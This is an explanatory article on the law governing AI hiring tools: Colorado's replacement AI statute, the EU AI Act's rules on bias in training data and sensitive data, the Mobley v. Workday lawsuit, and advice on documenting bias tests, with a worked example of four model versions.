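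Colorado's legislature dropped the most demanding parts of its law before they took effect. The 2024 act would have required reasonable care and annual impact assessments. Its replacement requires neither, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, though the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The new duties apply when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision, such as hiring. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* sets out what developers must give the businesses that use their tools, and Lowenstein Sandler says developers must keep records for three years. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the new law's liability provisions may still lead companies to do the assessments it no longer requires.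 That is plausible, but companies have less reason to pay for testing than they would under an explicit duty. The law's start could also be delayed because the AI company xAI has a pending legal challenge, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes.

The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Its Article 10 requires providers to examine training, validation and test data for bias and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. The provider has to consider the people on whom the employer will use the system, but the data need not include equal numbers from each group. A model trained only on current staff therefore needs more justification than one trained on a sample of applicants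 with slightly more men than women. An employer that turns a general language model into a résumé screener may take on a provider's duties.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them by sixteen months for systems used in employment, as National Law Review explains. It also made it easier to use sensitive data for correcting bias. European data-protection law restricts the use of information about race, health, religion and sexual orientation, but treats sex and age as ordinary personal data. Developers may need the restricted information to balance training data or measure selection rates. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, providers of high-risk systems may exceptionally process it when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus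 on AI has been published*, the main conditions are that synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice, and that the provider limits reuse, secures the data and deletes them once it has corrected the bias. The amendment extends this permission beyond providers of high-risk systems.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important US lawsuit over hiring software tests whether a vendor can be liable for screening that its customers do. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells human-resources software, in 2023. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she gave preliminary permission for people over 40 to pursue an age claim together.

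On 22 June 2026 the judge ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when the applicant and the job are outside the state, because the alleged conduct took place at its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also let a disability claim go ahead, which alleges that the software rejects people through proxies for illness or disability, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

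Workday now wants to stop the plaintiffs from suing as a group. In filings on 10 November, it argued that its customers choose which features to switch on and their recruiters decide whom to reject, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also argued that no evidence shows its AI features scored most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

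Workday has publicly said that it tests its products rigorously and that they evaluate only qualifications, not protected traits. Excluding protected traits doesn't rebut a disparate-impact claim, since a model that isn't given applicants' ages can still reject older applicants more often. The statement about testing may matter more, because plaintiffs can ask for the tests. A vendor facing such a request needs results that cover the features and settings its customers used, and proxies such as employment gaps as well as names.

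It also needs to know whom the software scored. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data it handed over contain no ages. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Missing data can make a claim harder to prove, but a vendor without ages or logs will also struggle to show that its software treated older applicants fairly.

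### Records to keep

The developer should document which records it deleted, copied or reweighted, the weights it used, and the evidence that the original outcomes were biased. Without a written record of that evidence, a court may later see only a change made because of race or sex. The developer should also keep the original data, or a reliable way to reconstruct it, so that someone else can repeat the comparison.

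Failed tests and rejected versions belong in the same log. Suppose a developer tests four versions of a model for customer-support jobs on 2,000 men and 2,000 women, and each version advances the top 20%:

| Version | Men, women advanced | Women's impact ratio (95% interval) | Validity | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered data | 465, 335 | 0.72 (0.64–0.82) | 0.31 | Rejected: large gap |
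| Reweighing | 457, 343 | 0.75 (0.66–0.85) | 0.31 | Rejected: little change |
| Reweighing and a light penalty | 435, 365 | 0.84 (0.74–0.95) | 0.30 | Released, with a retest after 1,000 applicants |
| Reweighing and a strong penalty | 419, 381 | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) | 0.25 | Rejected: loss of validity |

If a woman later sues and points to the last version as a less discriminatory alternative, the employer can use the log to show what it would have lost by using that version. The log is also a risk, because a man rejected by the released model could cite it as proof that the developer chose the formula partly because it selected more women. Deleting the log would be worse, because an employer that destroys relevant records can face court sanctions and loses its own best evidence. National Law Review's article on the EEOC's agenda advises employers to run such analyses through lawyers to keep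 them confidential. But an employer that wants credit in court for its testing will generally have to disclose the results, including the unfavourable ones.

Each entry should name the job, location, applicant pool and cut-off for which the developer checked the model, along with the model version, the prompt and any settings the customer can change. In the example, an employer that advances only the top 5%, or uses the model to hire warehouse staff, has no test result to rely on. Vendors should pass these limits on to their customers and record which features each customer switched on.

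The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after a high-risk system goes on the market, but Article 4a requires them to delete sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. A developer working in Europe should therefore save the counts, selection rates and test code before deleting individuals' race or health data. In the United States, an employer facing a lawsuit must keep the individual records as well.
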